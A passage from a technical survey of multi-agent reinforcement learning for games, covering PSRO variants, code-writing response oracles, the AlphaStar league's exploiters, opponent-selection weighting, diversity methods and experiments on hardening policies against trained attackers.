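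Running separate simulated games to train each player is also wasteful. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response*, by Bighashdel, Simão and Oliehoek (2026), records one set of games between the current mixtures and trains every player's response from it. The simple version worked in Kuhn poker but stalled at a higher exploitability in Leduc hold'em, probably because the recorded games contained too few of the moves that a better response would make.

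The researchers fixed most of this by letting each player use the response still being trained for some of its moves during recording. With this change, 100 steps in Leduc hold'em took 1 million training games instead of the 2 million standard PSRO needed, and came close to the same accuracy. Going back to separate training at every tenth step closed the remaining gap and added about 100,000 games.

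Their theorem is less reassuring than these results. If players use the response still being trained for a share δ of their moves, the final mixture is within ε + 2Rδ of equilibrium, where ε is the error in the best responses and R is the full range of payoffs. The experiments worked best at δ = 0.5, where this bound is ε + R. The theorem guarantees nothing at that setting, because no player can lose more than R by playing badly.

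### Language models that write the responses

*Code-Space Response Oracles* (Hennes, Li and colleagues, 2026) replaced reinforcement learning with a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, that writes each response as a Python program. The prompt contains the rules of the game and either the current opponents' source code or a summary of how they play. In the most elaborate version, the AlphaEvolve system repeatedly has the model revise candidate programs and keeps those that score well against the current mixture.

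The researchers tested the method in matches of 1,000 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against 43 programs, most of them from past competitions. They also tested it in matches of 100 hands of Leduc hold'em against three opponents: an equilibrium strategy, a player who always calls, and one who folds whenever possible. The table gives average returns per match.

| Method | Rock-paper-scissors: average | Largest average loss to one opponent | Leduc: average | Largest average loss to one opponent |
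|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code-writing model with AlphaEvolve | 50.5 | 25.2 | 49.3 | 4.4 |
| PSRO with reinforcement learning | −108.9 | 423.2 | 13.3 | 58.4 |
| Equilibrium strategy in every hand | – | – | 39.8 | 0.0 |

The reinforcement-learning baseline was weak. In rock-paper-scissors, it scored well below zero, the average for a player who chooses every move at random. The loss columns are also poor evidence of security because they cover only fixed opponents that had not trained against the finished policies.

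The method depended on information about the opponents. When the model wrote a program in a single attempt, the largest average loss in rock-paper-scissors was 614 without a description of its opponents and 67 with one.

Many of the programs adapt during a match even though their code never changes. The best rock-paper-scissors program runs 32 predictors of the opponent's next move and gives most weight to those that have recently been right. The best poker program estimates how often its opponent folds, and bluffs constantly against a player who always folds.

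This makes the programs better at beating weak opponents, but it also lets strong opponents exploit them. In repeated rock-paper-scissors, only a player who chooses uniformly after every possible history has zero exploitability. Whenever one of these programs departs from uniform play, an opponent with a copy of the code can work out which move it favours and counter it.

### Deploying a mixture or a single network

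PSRO produces a collection of policies and a weight for each. The developer can freeze the collection and draw one policy from it before every game, as in fictitious play, or distil the collection by training a single network to imitate it.

Freezing only the newest policy is simpler than freezing the full mixture, but usually less reliable. Lanctot and colleagues trained laser tag agents in several separate runs, then measured how much of their reward they lost when they played with agents from other runs. On three maps, the full mixture lost 5.5%, 8.2% and 15.0%, while the newest policy alone lost 14.7%, 27.0% and 11.8%. Agents trained only by ordinary reinforcement learning lost 34% to 72%. The test measures how well agents cope with unfamiliar players, not how much a dedicated attacker could gain.

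When one policy is drawn for each game, an opponent can infer during play which one it is facing. Suppose a single game is a match of 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, and the collection holds three policies that always play rock, paper and scissors respectively. Mixing them with equal weights is unexploitable for one round, but over the whole match the first move reveals which policy is playing, and the opponent can win the other 99 rounds.

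An opponent usually infers the policy more gradually. Suppose a system has drawn one of two poker policies with equal probability, and in a certain situation the first bluffs 60% of the time and the second 20%. An opponent who knows both policies can be 75% sure of facing the first after one bluff in that situation, 90% sure after two, and 96% sure after three.

If the developer measures exploitability over the whole match, the result accounts for this, because a best response can use everything it observes. PSRO can account for it too, if it trains on whole matches and its policies have memory. In the rock-paper-scissors example, the next best response would watch the first move and then beat it for the rest of the match, so training would continue. The danger remains if training treats each round as a separate game but the deployed system draws a policy only once per match, or if training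 stops before any such opponent has joined the population.

An opponent may still be able to infer which policy is playing after the collection is distilled. A single policy can reproduce a mixture exactly if it remembers everything it has seen and done, a result that Bighashdel and colleagues take from the mathematician Harold Kuhn. An opponent can learn as much from such a copy as from the original mixture. An exact copy of the rock-paper-scissors mixture would open at random and then repeat its first move for the rest of the match. An exact copy of the mixture of two poker policies would bluff 40% of the time at first and 50% after it had bluffed once.

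A network that cannot see earlier hands would bluff 40% of the time in every hand, so a run of bluffs would reveal nothing new, but the network would no longer be the same policy. This change helps in rock-paper-scissors, because the network would play uniformly in every round. It would do harm in a game where a player hides a force on the left or the right and later has to attack from the same side, because a network that cannot see its earlier choice would pick the wrong side half the time. Developers therefore have to measure the exploitability of the distilled network itself.

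A frozen policy can also make inferences about its opponent. A policy that trains against a mixture of opponents does better if it can recognise which one it is facing, and a policy with memory can learn to do this within a game. In Leduc hold'em, Lanctot and colleagues found that PSRO won more from fixed opponents than neural fictitious self-play did, although it was more exploitable. They suggested that its policies had learned to recognise flaws in weaker opponents and adjust during play.

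*Online Double Oracle* (2022) describes a version of the algorithm that keeps adding strategies and changing their weights as it plays, so unlike a frozen mixture or a distilled network, it carries information from one game to the next. After T rounds, its average shortfall compared with the best single strategy in hindsight is at most proportional to √(k log k / T), where k is the number of strategies it effectively uses. Because it adapts between games, it can profit from an opponent's mistakes over time, which a frozen mixture can do only within a single game.

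## The AlphaStar league and its two kinds of exploiter

The AlphaStar league trained twelve neural networks side by side for 44 days and chose their opponents with a simple formula based on win rates, whereas PSRO solves a meta-game between training runs. Vinyals and colleagues describe the two methods as related, but the league gives its learners different roles. Three of the networks, the main agents, were candidates for release, and the other nine were exploiters.

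In a StarCraft II match, two players gather resources, build bases and produce armies, and each sees only what its own units can see. Each plays one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg), which have different units and buildings. A player has to commit resources before knowing what the opponent is preparing, and many strategies form cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

DeepMind's announcement of the system, *AlphaStar* (2019), explains the reasoning behind exploiters. Fictitious self-play had not produced strong StarCraft agents. People who want to improve at the game often ask friends to practise one strategy against them. The friend may lose to everyone else with that strategy, but still exposes a flaw that the player can correct.

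### Who plays whom

All twelve networks start from a policy trained to imitate human players. As they learn, the league saves frozen copies of them, which remain available as opponents until training ends.

| | Main agents | Main exploiters | League exploiters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | 3, one per race | 3, one per race | 6, two per race |
| Opponents | Current main agents and all saved players | Current main agents, or saved versions of them | All saved players |
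| When the league saves a copy | Every 2 billion steps | After winning over 70% of games against all three main agents, or after 4 billion steps | After winning over 70% of games against every player in the league, or after 2 billion steps |
| Return to the imitation policy | Never | After every save | After a save, with probability 25% |

Main agents play 35% of their games against current main agents, which is self-play. Another 50% are against saved players of every kind, and the hardest opponents appear most often. The last 15% are against saved main exploiters and earlier main agents that the agent in training can no longer beat. If there are none, these games become self-play.

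DI-engine's *Source code for ding.league.starcraft_player*, an open-source implementation of the league, shows one way to run the 15% share. The program first looks for a saved main exploiter that still beats the main agent by a wide margin. If it finds one, it picks an opponent from the saved main exploiters, favouring the hardest. Otherwise it looks for an earlier main agent that the current one does not reliably beat. If it finds neither, it returns to self-play.

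The main agents' schedule includes no games against current exploiters. Each network learns only from the games scheduled for it, so a main agent starts learning to counter a new exploit only after a frozen copy of the exploiter joins the league.

A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents. At first it may lose nearly every game and have little to learn from, so if its chance of winning is below 20%, it plays half its games against saved versions of the main agents, mostly ones close to its own level. League exploiters look for strategies that no player in the league can beat. Main exploiters do not target league exploiters, so a league exploiter can keep a strategy that has obvious weaknesses.

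Suppose the latest main agent has started leaving its base undefended for a few seconds, and no agent in the league has learned to defend against an early air attack. A main exploiter can win by attacking the base during those seconds. That attack fails against older players, so a league exploiter gains more by learning the air attack.

Resetting the exploiters encourages them to find different strategies. An exploiter that was never reset might keep refining an attack that the main agent had already learned to stop. Han, Xiong and colleagues (2020), who reimplemented the league at a smaller scale in *TStarBot-X*, calculated that AlphaStar's main exploiters restarted about once a day and its league exploiters about every two days on average.

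After training, the researchers kept one main agent per race for the games against people and used none of the exploiters. AlphaStar is a single network for each race, unlike PSRO's collection of frozen policies, so all the variety in its play has to come from that network's action probabilities.

### Choosing opponents by win rate

Vinyals and colleagues found that choosing saved opponents uniformly, as in fictitious self-play, wasted many games on players the learner already beat almost every time. Their alternative, prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), uses the learner's estimated win rate against each saved player. If learner A has a win rate of x(B) against player B, then

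probability of playing B = f(x(B)) / sum of f(x(C)) over all candidate players C.

The function f determines which opponents get priority, and the league uses two versions:

- the "hard" weighting, f(x) = (1 − x)^p, where a larger p concentrates more games on the hardest opponents;
- the "variance" weighting, f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents near the learner's own level.

Suppose the learner wins 90% of games against one saved player, 50% against a second and 20% against a third. With p = 2, the value DI-engine uses, the hard weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, so the third player appears in 0.64/0.90, or 71%, of games. The variance weights are 0.09, 0.25 and 0.16, so the second player appears most often, in 0.25/0.50, or 50%, of games.

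| Learner's win rate against the opponent | Uniform choice | Hard weighting, p = 2 | Variance weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33% | 1% | 18% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 28% | 50% |
| 0.2 | 33% | 71% | 32% |

Hard weighting, the default, gives the most games to opponents the learner never beats, even though a learner that loses every game gets little information about what to change. Variance weighting gives those opponents no games. The league uses variance weighting for main exploiters that have just restarted and for struggling main agents, so that they can work their way up through opponents they sometimes beat.

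### Why rare exploits survive

Only one of the hundreds of saved players in a league may use a particular exploit. Suppose the league holds 900 players, and a main agent wins 95% of its games against 899 of them but only 10% against the last, an exploiter. If opponents are chosen uniformly, the exploiter appears in one game in 900. Learning to beat it as often as the others would raise the main agent's average win rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Such a small gain creates almost no pressure to correct the weakness, which may remain if correcting it would slightly lower the win rate against other players.

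With hard weighting and p = 2, the exploiter has a weight of 0.9² = 0.81. The other 899 players have weights of 0.0025 each, or about 2.25 in total. The exploiter therefore appears in about 26% of the games chosen this way. Main agents choose half their games by this rule, so this one exploit would take up about 13% of training, not counting any games from the 15% share.

The priority falls as the main agent improves. Once the main agent wins half its games against the exploiter, the exploiter's share drops from 26% to 10%, and at a 95% win rate the exploiter appears no more often than any other opponent. If the main agent later forgets the defence, the share rises again, because the league keeps updating its win-rate estimates.

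According to Vinyals and colleagues, uniform choice trains for the best average result against the league, whereas hard weighting roughly trains for the best result against the hardest opponent. The second goal is closer to low exploitability, although it covers only saved players. Robinson's convergence theorem applies to the uniform average of exact best responses, so it doesn't guarantee that PFSP converges.

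### How human games keep strategies varied

An exploiter can add an attack to the league only if it discovers that attack in training. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of a policy that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it builds a few air units and uses them clumsily, it will lose more often, so reinforcement learning will discourage building them before the policy has learned to use them. Random exploration is very unlikely to produce the thousands of correct actions needed to build air units and use them well.

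Each network in the league began by imitating 971,000 recorded games from human players in the top 22%, then 16,000 games won by stronger players. Reinforcement learning then penalized each network for moving its action probabilities away from those of the imitation policy.

Third, main agents received a description of a strategy from a randomly chosen human game. The description listed the first 20 units and buildings the player made and what appeared over the whole game. In some games the agent earned extra reward for following the description, so it kept practising strategies that it might otherwise have abandoned. In other games it chose its own strategy.

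The researchers tested these additions in smaller experiments on one map, with only Protoss players. The results are Elo ratings, on a scale where a program that never acts scores 0 and StarCraft's "very easy" built-in opponent scores 418.

| Use of human games | Elo |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Imitation only, without reinforcement learning | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning that starts from imitation | 1,020 |
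| The same, with a penalty for leaving the imitation policy | 1,400 |
| The same, with strategy descriptions as well | 1,540 |

Without human games, the agent was weaker than the easiest built-in opponent in the comparison. When the agent imitated human play only at the start, reinforcement learning then added just 84 points. Most of the later gain came from keeping the agent close to human play throughout training.

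The exploiters also started by imitating human players, so they probably found attacks that are easier to reach from ordinary human play than from an arbitrary starting point. This suits a program that will face people on a public server, but it gives less assurance against an attacker who uses methods no human player would try.

### Scale and cost

Each of the twelve learners used 32 third-generation tensor processing units (TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks) and ran 16,000 matches at a time. Han and colleagues report totals of 192,000 simultaneous matches, 3,072 TPU cores and 50,400 ordinary processor cores. Over the 44 days, the league created almost 900 players.

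*Reincarnating Reinforcement Learning* (2022) estimated that repeating the run would cost an independent researcher $3,244,032 at list prices (12 learners × 32 TPUs × 1,056 hours × $8). The estimate covers only the TPUs and excludes tuning and evaluation. Nine of the twelve learners were exploiters, so about $2.4 million of the total would go to training opponents that the researchers never intended to release.

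Han and colleagues found that a small copy of the league did not work the same way. Their system generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's rate and processed them at 1/30 of its rate. They trained one main agent with two exploiters of each kind, using only the Zerg race. In several runs, the main agent settled within days on one of two early attacks, and the whole league used few kinds of unit.

The exploiters were part of the problem. Training them for as many steps as AlphaStar's exploiters would have taken more than ten days per restart. With fewer steps, they could hardly catch up with a main agent that never restarted, and they fell further behind as training went on. The imitation policy was also weaker than AlphaStar's, so each reset set an exploiter back further. A developer who copies the league's structure on a small budget may therefore get exploiters that find very few weaknesses.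 The next section covers later designs, including the goal-conditioned exploiters of *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, which find weaknesses more effectively.

### What each kind of exploiter added

Vinyals and colleagues measured the exploiters' contribution in the same simplified setting, with up to 10 billion steps of training. They started with main agents alone, then added main exploiters, then league exploiters.

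| League | Elo of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| Main agents and main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
| Main agents and both kinds of exploiter | 1,824 | 62% |

The exploiters raised the main agents' rating by 284 points in total. A player with that advantage would win 67% or 76% of games, depending on which of the paper's two rating formulas one uses. The two kinds of exploiter contributed similar amounts, so neither made the other redundant.

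The test opponents were 17 agents that followed particular human strategies, plus 20 early main agents and 20 early league exploiters from the full AlphaStar run. More than a third of the opponents therefore came from the same kind of exploiter training that the experiment was evaluating. Each exploiter also needed its own learner, and the experiment does not show whether using the same computation to train the main agents more would have helped as much.

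Relative population performance compares whole leagues. It is the first league's expected result when both leagues play their equilibrium mixtures, the combinations of players that do best against the other league. The researchers present it as a measure of exploitability, on which exploiters made a large difference.

Comparing two leagues can still miss weaknesses that neither has discovered. For example, a league of rock and paper scores 100% against a league of only rock by choosing paper, even though paper loses every game to scissors, which neither league has.

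### Strength and forgetting

The league mixed self-play with games against saved players as a compromise. In another simplified experiment without exploiters, Vinyals and colleagues compared four ways of choosing opponents. They measured forgetting as each agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Opponents | Elo | Lowest win rate against a past version |
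|---|---|---|
| All past players equally (fictitious self-play) | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, weighted by difficulty (PFSP) | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current version only (self-play) | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half PFSP | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play was almost as strong as the mixture, only 21 points behind. But on average, it won less than half its games against the past version that was hardest for it to beat. If a developer had frozen the self-play agent based on ratings alone, an opponent with a copy of that version could have had the advantage. Playing only past versions prevented most of the forgetting but produced much weaker agents in the same number of steps. The mixture kept the fast learning of self-play and led to the least forgetting.

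The full league also showed little sign of cycling among its main agents. At each stage of training, the researchers calculated an equilibrium mixture of all the players saved so far. Most of the weight went to recent players, which suggests that new strategies largely replaced old ones. One main agent, for example, joined the mixture on day 20 and dropped out five days later, after newer agents surpassed it.

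Some sets of three players in the league formed cycles like rock-paper-scissors, in which each player beat the next at least 70% of the time. About 3 million of these cycles included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 consisted entirely of main agents. One would expect this if exploiters specialise in attacks that work against particular opponents, while main agents learn to handle all of them.

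### Opponents from outside the league

Vinyals and colleagues also tested the main agents against 17 validation agents from outside the league. They trained these agents without exploiters and had each follow a strategy chosen by hand, such as an early attack with defensive cannons or a quick move to flying units. Each validation agent played 160 games against the main agents, and its strategy counted as beaten if the main agents won more than 80. The share of strategies beaten rose steadily during the 44 days.

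The main agents were therefore learning defences that worked beyond the players they had met. But none of the validation agents had trained against the finished AlphaStar to find its weaknesses, as a held-out exploiter would. Their strategies came from human play, which the main agents had practised throughout training. The threshold is also lenient, because a validation agent that won 79 of its 160 games would still count as beaten.

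The second piece of evidence is that main exploiters became less successful as training continued. Vinyals and colleagues took this as a sign that the main agents were becoming more robust. Han and colleagues thought the same results showed that main exploiters could rarely catch up with the main agents later in training, and recommended using the computation elsewhere.

Both explanations may be partly right. A main exploiter trained for at most 4 billion steps, or about 22 hours at AlphaStar's training speed, before it was reset to a policy trained to imitate humans. By the end, its targets had trained for 44 days. The main exploiters' falling success shows that they were finding fewer winning attacks in a day of training, but they might still have found some with a longer search. However, Han and colleagues point out that league exploiters kept improving even though they restarted every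 two days on average.

Someone attacking the released program would have several advantages over a main exploiter. The attacker has no deadline and can keep building on a partly successful strategy. The target is frozen, whereas the main agents kept learning while exploiters trained against them. The attacker also needs to beat only one of the three agents and does not have to start from human play. However, few attackers could run 16,000 matches at once.

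A high rating within the league is also weak evidence that an agent will do well against outsiders. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) trained agents for a card game by league self-play. The agent trained with fixed outside opponents in the mix ranked lower against other league agents, but did better than the alternatives against every outside opponent tested.

*Reinforcement Learning* reports a more direct test in a different two-player game. The researchers froze the highest-rated agent from league training and trained a new exploiter against it until the exploiter stopped improving. The exploiter succeeded about 94% of the time from either side, so a policy can come out on top in league training and still lose almost every game to an attacker trained specifically against it. The researchers still concluded that league training and PSRO can make policies more robust than the single-player policy that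 training started from. The game and the training differed from AlphaStar's, so the 94% figure is weak evidence of how often a new exploiter would beat AlphaStar.

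## How exploiters are trained and how many are needed

An exploiter has an easier task than the agent it attacks. Its target is frozen, so training it is an ordinary single-agent learning problem, like learning a best response in fictitious self-play. The exploiter needs only one winning strategy, which it can repeat in every game because the target doesn't adapt. A main agent has to defend against every strategy while its opponents keep changing.

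An exploiter can need far less training than its target. *Reducing Exploitability with Population Based Training* (Czempin and Gleave, 2022) describes earlier attacks by Gleave and colleagues on policies that controlled simulated robots. The attackers beat their targets after training for 3% as many steps as the targets had. In a game where the attacker had to stop its opponent from getting past, it learned to fall over and curl into a ball, which destabilised the target but would fail against most opponents.

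An exploiter can still miss a weakness. It may win too rarely to learn much, as AlphaStar's main exploiters do when they start. It can also settle on a tactic that works and never find a better one, because every small change makes it lose more games.

*An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (Song, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from simulated eleven-a-side football. Policies trained against the game's strongest built-in team learned to send everyone upfield. The built-in team often strayed offside, and the trained policies then charged at its goal. When the researchers kept this team in a PSRO population, later policies still charged, whatever extra rewards they received. One policy began to defend but lost to the built-in team, and the next gave up defending and beat it again.

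Part of the problem was that each new policy started from the previous one. This saved training time, but successive policies played in much the same style. Adding more exploiters to a league helps little if they all find the same weakness.

### Using the target's own estimates

In a zero-sum game, a position that is bad for the target is good for the exploiter. Bairamian, Marcotte and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Exploiter*, use this fact to give the exploiter feedback after every move. Their targets include a network that estimates the score they can expect after each action. If s′ is the position that follows the exploiter's move, the exploiter receives

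R − αγ × (maximum of Q(s′, a) over the target's actions a),

where R is the game's own reward, Q is the target's estimate, γ is a discount slightly below 1 and α sets the weight of the extra term. The extra term disappears when the game ends.

The researchers also shift the extra term so that it is never positive. Otherwise, an exploiter might collect reward indefinitely by repeating a favourable cycle of positions. Suppose a win scores 10, a loss scores −10 and α is 0.01. A move then lowers the exploiter's reward by about 0.15 if the target's expected score after it is +5, and by about 0.05 if that score is −5.

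The weight has to be small because the target learned its estimates against other opponents. In Connect 4, exploiters trained against a program that looked only three moves ahead. An exploiter that relied entirely on the program's evaluations ended with an average score of about −0.75, where −1 means losing every game. With a weight of α = 0.01 on those evaluations, exploiters learned much faster than they did from the final result alone.

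This kind of feedback is least helpful in the positions that the target misjudges most. If the target rates a losing position as winning, the feedback penalizes the exploiter for reaching it. A developer who trained only exploiters of this kind might therefore miss the target's weaknesses in those positions.

The largest test used duels in For Honor, a commercial fighting game. Each exploiter started from random play and counted as successful once it won 85% of duels against a frozen main agent. In 100 hours, the league with the extra feedback produced 16 successful exploiters, while a league that rewarded only the final result produced 13. In a separate comparison of the best runs, the main agent from the league with extra feedback won 80% of 1,000 duels against the main agent from the other league.

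More successful exploiters did not always produce a stronger main agent. The researchers also tried a "defensive" exploiter, which lost reward whenever it was hit. In its best 24-hour run, it succeeded more often than the exploiter that learned only from results. But the main agent from its league lost 67% of its duels against the main agent from the results-only league. These comparisons use one run of each kind, and the researchers did not train new exploiters against the finished agents.

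### Giving each exploiter a goal

*A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II* introduces ROA-Star, a modified AlphaStar league. When the researchers rebuilt the original league, its exploiters gradually lost the ability to beat the main agent. The researchers suggest that searching freely through all possible strategies becomes too hard once the main agent is strong.

ROA-Star therefore gives most exploiters a strategy to follow, chosen from 193 that the researchers took from human games. The main agent practises the same strategies, so the league can record how closely the agent follows each one and how often it wins with it. The league uses these records to choose which strategies to give the exploiters.

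| | Exploitative exploiter | Explorative exploiter | Exploiter without a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of exploiters | 30% | 50% | 20% |
| Strategy | One of the 10% with which the main agent wins most | One of the 15% that the main agent follows least accurately | Free choice |
| Starting point | Current main agent | Imitation policy | Imitation policy |
| Intended discovery | Mistakes in controlling units | Strategies that the league has neglected | Any weakness |

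An exploiter keeps the same strategy until its next reset, so it has the whole period to refine it. AlphaStar rewarded agents for overall resemblance to a strategy description, so an agent could build the common items and skip the essential ones. Explorative exploiters earn reward for each correct item only until their first mistake, and an extra training term steers them towards the item they should have built.

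The researchers tested this change on six neglected build orders. After 400 million steps, exploiters with AlphaStar's reward never built the last item correctly. With the change, exploiters that had completed the earlier items built the last one correctly 50% to 80% of the time.

The researchers then trained ROA-Star and their copy of AlphaStar for ten days with equal computing resources. Each league's final main agent played every player from both leagues.

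| | Copy of AlphaStar | ROA-Star |
|---|---|---|
| Main agent's average win rate | 70.2% | 84.1% |
| Main agent's lowest win rate against any player | 1% | 44% |
| Diversity score of the exploiters | 0.002 | 0.229 |

The averages differ by only 14 percentage points, but at least one player beat the copied AlphaStar agent almost every time. The 44% figure is not an upper limit on how often a new exploiter could win, because every opponent in this test came from one of the two leagues.

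To calculate the diversity score, the researchers recorded which units and technologies each exploiter used against the same opponent. They then made a table of the similarity between every pair of exploiters and took its determinant. For two exploiters with similarity s, this gives 1 − s². The score is 0 if they play identically and 0.75 if their similarity is 0.5.

ROA-Star also changes how agents respond during a game. A separate network learns from human games to predict what the opponent has built or is researching out of sight. The policy receives a summary of this prediction, and agents get extra reward when their scouting makes the prediction more accurate. In a five-day experiment, these additions raised the main agent's win rate against one specialised opponent from 22% to 52%, and against three others by 6 to 10 percentage points.

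The finished agent won 12 of 20 games against one professional player and 10 of 20 against each of two others. Training against better exploiters had produced an agent that strong players could not consistently beat in 20 games. It led all three players at first, but its win rate fell as they learned how it played.

### Starting exploiters in different places

Han and colleagues had earlier tried to widen the narrow range of strategies in their copy of the AlphaStar league by changing where exploiters start. They trained six additional imitation policies, each on human games that featured a particular unit or strategy, such as flying Mutalisks or an early attack with workers. They used these policies in a new league with three additional kinds of exploiter:

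- A specific exploiter starts from one of the six policies.
- An evolutionary exploiter continues from whichever earlier exploiter of its kind has the best win rate against the main agent.
- An adaptive evolutionary exploiter continues from an earlier one that wins 20% to 50% of games against the main agent. If there is none, it starts again from an imitation policy.

The adaptive version chooses the candidate whose win rate is closest to 50%. If two unfinished attacks win 48% and 40% of their games, it develops the first. It can therefore keep improving an attack that is nearly good enough, whereas resetting AlphaStar's exploiters discarded such attacks.

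After five days with the same computing resources, the new league used a much wider range of units and buildings than the copied one. This shows that the copied league's narrow range of strategies came partly from how it trained its exploiters, though the comparison doesn't measure exploitability.

Training against a strong exploiter can also teach the main agent a response that works poorly against other opponents. For a time, the main agent built air defences whenever its opponent walled off its base, even before seeing any flying units, because a strong exploiter in the league was walling itself in and then attacking by air. This response would waste resources against a player who walled in for another reason. Han and colleagues also warn that adding evolutionary exploiters to a league too often can fill it with similar attacks.

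Song and colleagues found it easier to shape a policy's style by choosing its training opponents than by adding extra rewards. When they rewarded passing, their football teams made many needless passes. A team trained with simple rewards for goals learned to pass well when its opponents pressed hard for the ball. Song and colleagues later used policies with different styles as starting points for exploiters. In the later stages of league training, each exploiter took one to two days to reach an 80% win rate.

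### Rewarding diversity directly

Instead of choosing strategies by hand, a developer can score a population's diversity and train policies to increase it. Balduzzi and colleagues wanted a score that ignored differences with no effect on results. They defined effective diversity as

d = sum over all i and j of pᵢ × pⱼ × max(Aᵢⱼ, 0),

where pᵢ is policy i's weight in the meta-game equilibrium and Aᵢⱼ is its average result against policy j. Only wins between policies with positive weight count.

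In a population of rock, paper and scissors, each policy has weight 1/3, so each of the three winning pairs contributes 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9 and the score d is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. Adding a second copy of scissors doesn't change the score, because the two copies share the original weight. Adding a policy that loses to all the others doesn't change it either, even if that policy plays in an unusual way.

Rectified Nash response trains each policy that has positive weight in the Nash equilibrium against the opponents it already beats or ties. Each policy learns to win more decisively, which makes the population more varied. Training every policy against opponents that beat it would make the population less varied. For example, rock trained against paper becomes more like scissors.

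Balduzzi and colleagues tested the method in Colonel Blotto, where each player divides ten coins among three areas and tries to win the most areas. Across a wide range of training budgets, the method's populations beat those from self-play and from PSRO with equal or equilibrium weights. However, the researchers acknowledge that the method can produce many specialists that each exploit one opponent and are useless against the rest.

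A diverse population can also remain exploitable. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games*, measured diversity by differences in the policies themselves. They tested their method in a game with seven equally spaced regions of strong play, where both ordinary PSRO and rectified Nash response became trapped. Its final population was significantly less exploitable. In Leduc poker and in a game built from AlphaStar's results, the method also reduced exploitability more than the methods it was compared with.

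Global PSRO, the 2026 method described earlier, avoids this problem by choosing new policies for their estimated effect on exploitability instead of their diversity.

### How many opponents a game demands

The number of opponents a league needs depends partly on how many strategies of similar strength beat one another in cycles. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues, 2020) proposes that games people enjoy are shaped like a spinning top, where height is a strategy's strength and width is how much the strategies at that height cycle. The shape is narrow at both ends because the worst strategies lose to almost everything and the best beat almost everything. It is wide in the middle because there are many styles there, each good against some and bad against others.

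In a simplified version, strategies form layers, and each strategy beats all those in lower layers. Cycles occur only within a layer. Suppose training keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a strategy that beats every current member. Czarnecki and colleagues prove that this process reaches the top layer if the population is at least as large as the strongest layer it has reached. If it has not passed the widest layer, the population must be at least as large as that layer.

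Rock, paper and scissors could form one such layer. A population with only one strategy at a time can cycle through them forever. If the population contains all three, no strategy in the layer beats every member, so the next addition has to come from a higher layer.

Under the model, imitating human players may be so useful at the start of a league because it lets training begin above the widest layers. The model also predicts that agents need fewer varied opponents as they approach the top.

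The middle can be enormous. The proof uses strategies that treat their early moves as a code. Each strategy signals its number, reads its opponent's, and then wins or loses on purpose according to a prepared table. If each player can send n bits before the result is settled, 2ⁿ strategies can have any pattern of wins and losses among them. Go allows at least 1,000 bits, so it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. People would not normally play this way, but a developer cannot cover every cycle by adding opponents.

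In an experiment, the researchers sampled about 1,000 agents for each of several board games. They began with a population of the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest member with the weakest agent that beat the population on average. Small populations cycled, but above a critical size, training reached the strongest agents in almost every game. In an artificial game made entirely of cycles, no population size was enough.

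Colonel Blotto does not have a narrow top either. Strong play requires mixing more and more strategies, because any arrangement of the coins can be reordered into others that are equally good. The success of rectified Nash response in Blotto is therefore weak evidence that it would work in games such as StarCraft.

A developer cannot calculate the critical size from the rules alone, because that would require searching the whole game. Trained networks also do not fit neatly into layers of strength. The robot that curls into a ball would lose to most opponents, yet it beats a capable policy, which could not happen if every stronger strategy beat every weaker one. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that cycles may affect learning algorithms more than they affect people.

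### What larger populations achieved in two small games

Czempin and Gleave tested population size directly. They hardened each policy against n opponents that differed only in their random starting weights, then trained new attackers against the finished policy. Hardening alternated between training the policy and training its opponents. Every opponent trained for as many steps as the policy, so hardening took n + 1 times as many steps as training the policy alone.

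In Laser Tag, two players move around a grid and score points by tagging each other with a beam. In Simple Push, a defender knows which of two landmarks is the target, and an aggressor has to infer the target by watching the defender. The researchers hardened the aggressor because attacks on the defender were weak even after ordinary self-play.

The policies trained for 25 million steps and the attackers for up to 50 million. Most conditions used five policies, each attacked three times.

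| | Laser Tag | Simple Push |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents used in hardening | 20, 40, 60 or 80 | 2, 4, 8 or 16 |
| Attack on a self-play policy | Attackers came out ahead after fewer than 15 million steps on average | Attackers earned almost twice the normal return after 25 million steps |
| Attack on a hardened policy | Attackers needed more steps as the population grew, and almost twice as many with 80 opponents | Attackers needed at least 25 million steps to gain an advantage |
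| Effect of more opponents | Continued gains, but smaller ones | No clear gain beyond two |

With 80 opponents, the developer used 81 times as much computation for training, while the average computation an attacker needed less than doubled. Czempin and Gleave argue that this can still be worthwhile if the developer has far more computing power or can limit how often an attacker plays against the system. They do not expect it to stop an attacker with the resources of a state.

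The number of training steps an attacker needs to succeed is also not a measure of exploitability. In Laser Tag, attackers that kept training eventually beat the hardened policies on average. Against self-play policies, the attackers' average performance fell after about 20 million steps, so by the end these policies looked more robust than the hardened ones. The researchers suspect that the attackers' training had become unstable. Some self-play policies had also resisted attack from the start, so the average doesn't reliably describe any one policy.

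Czempin and Gleave suggest that two opponents were enough in Simple Push because the game has only a few broad strategies. The weakness may also have been unusually easy to remove. Attackers could not beat self-play policies in the original game, so the researchers added a channel through which players could send meaningless signals. Attacks succeeded when the channel had 50 or more possible signals. A policy could perhaps learn to ignore the channel after playing two opponents that used it differently.

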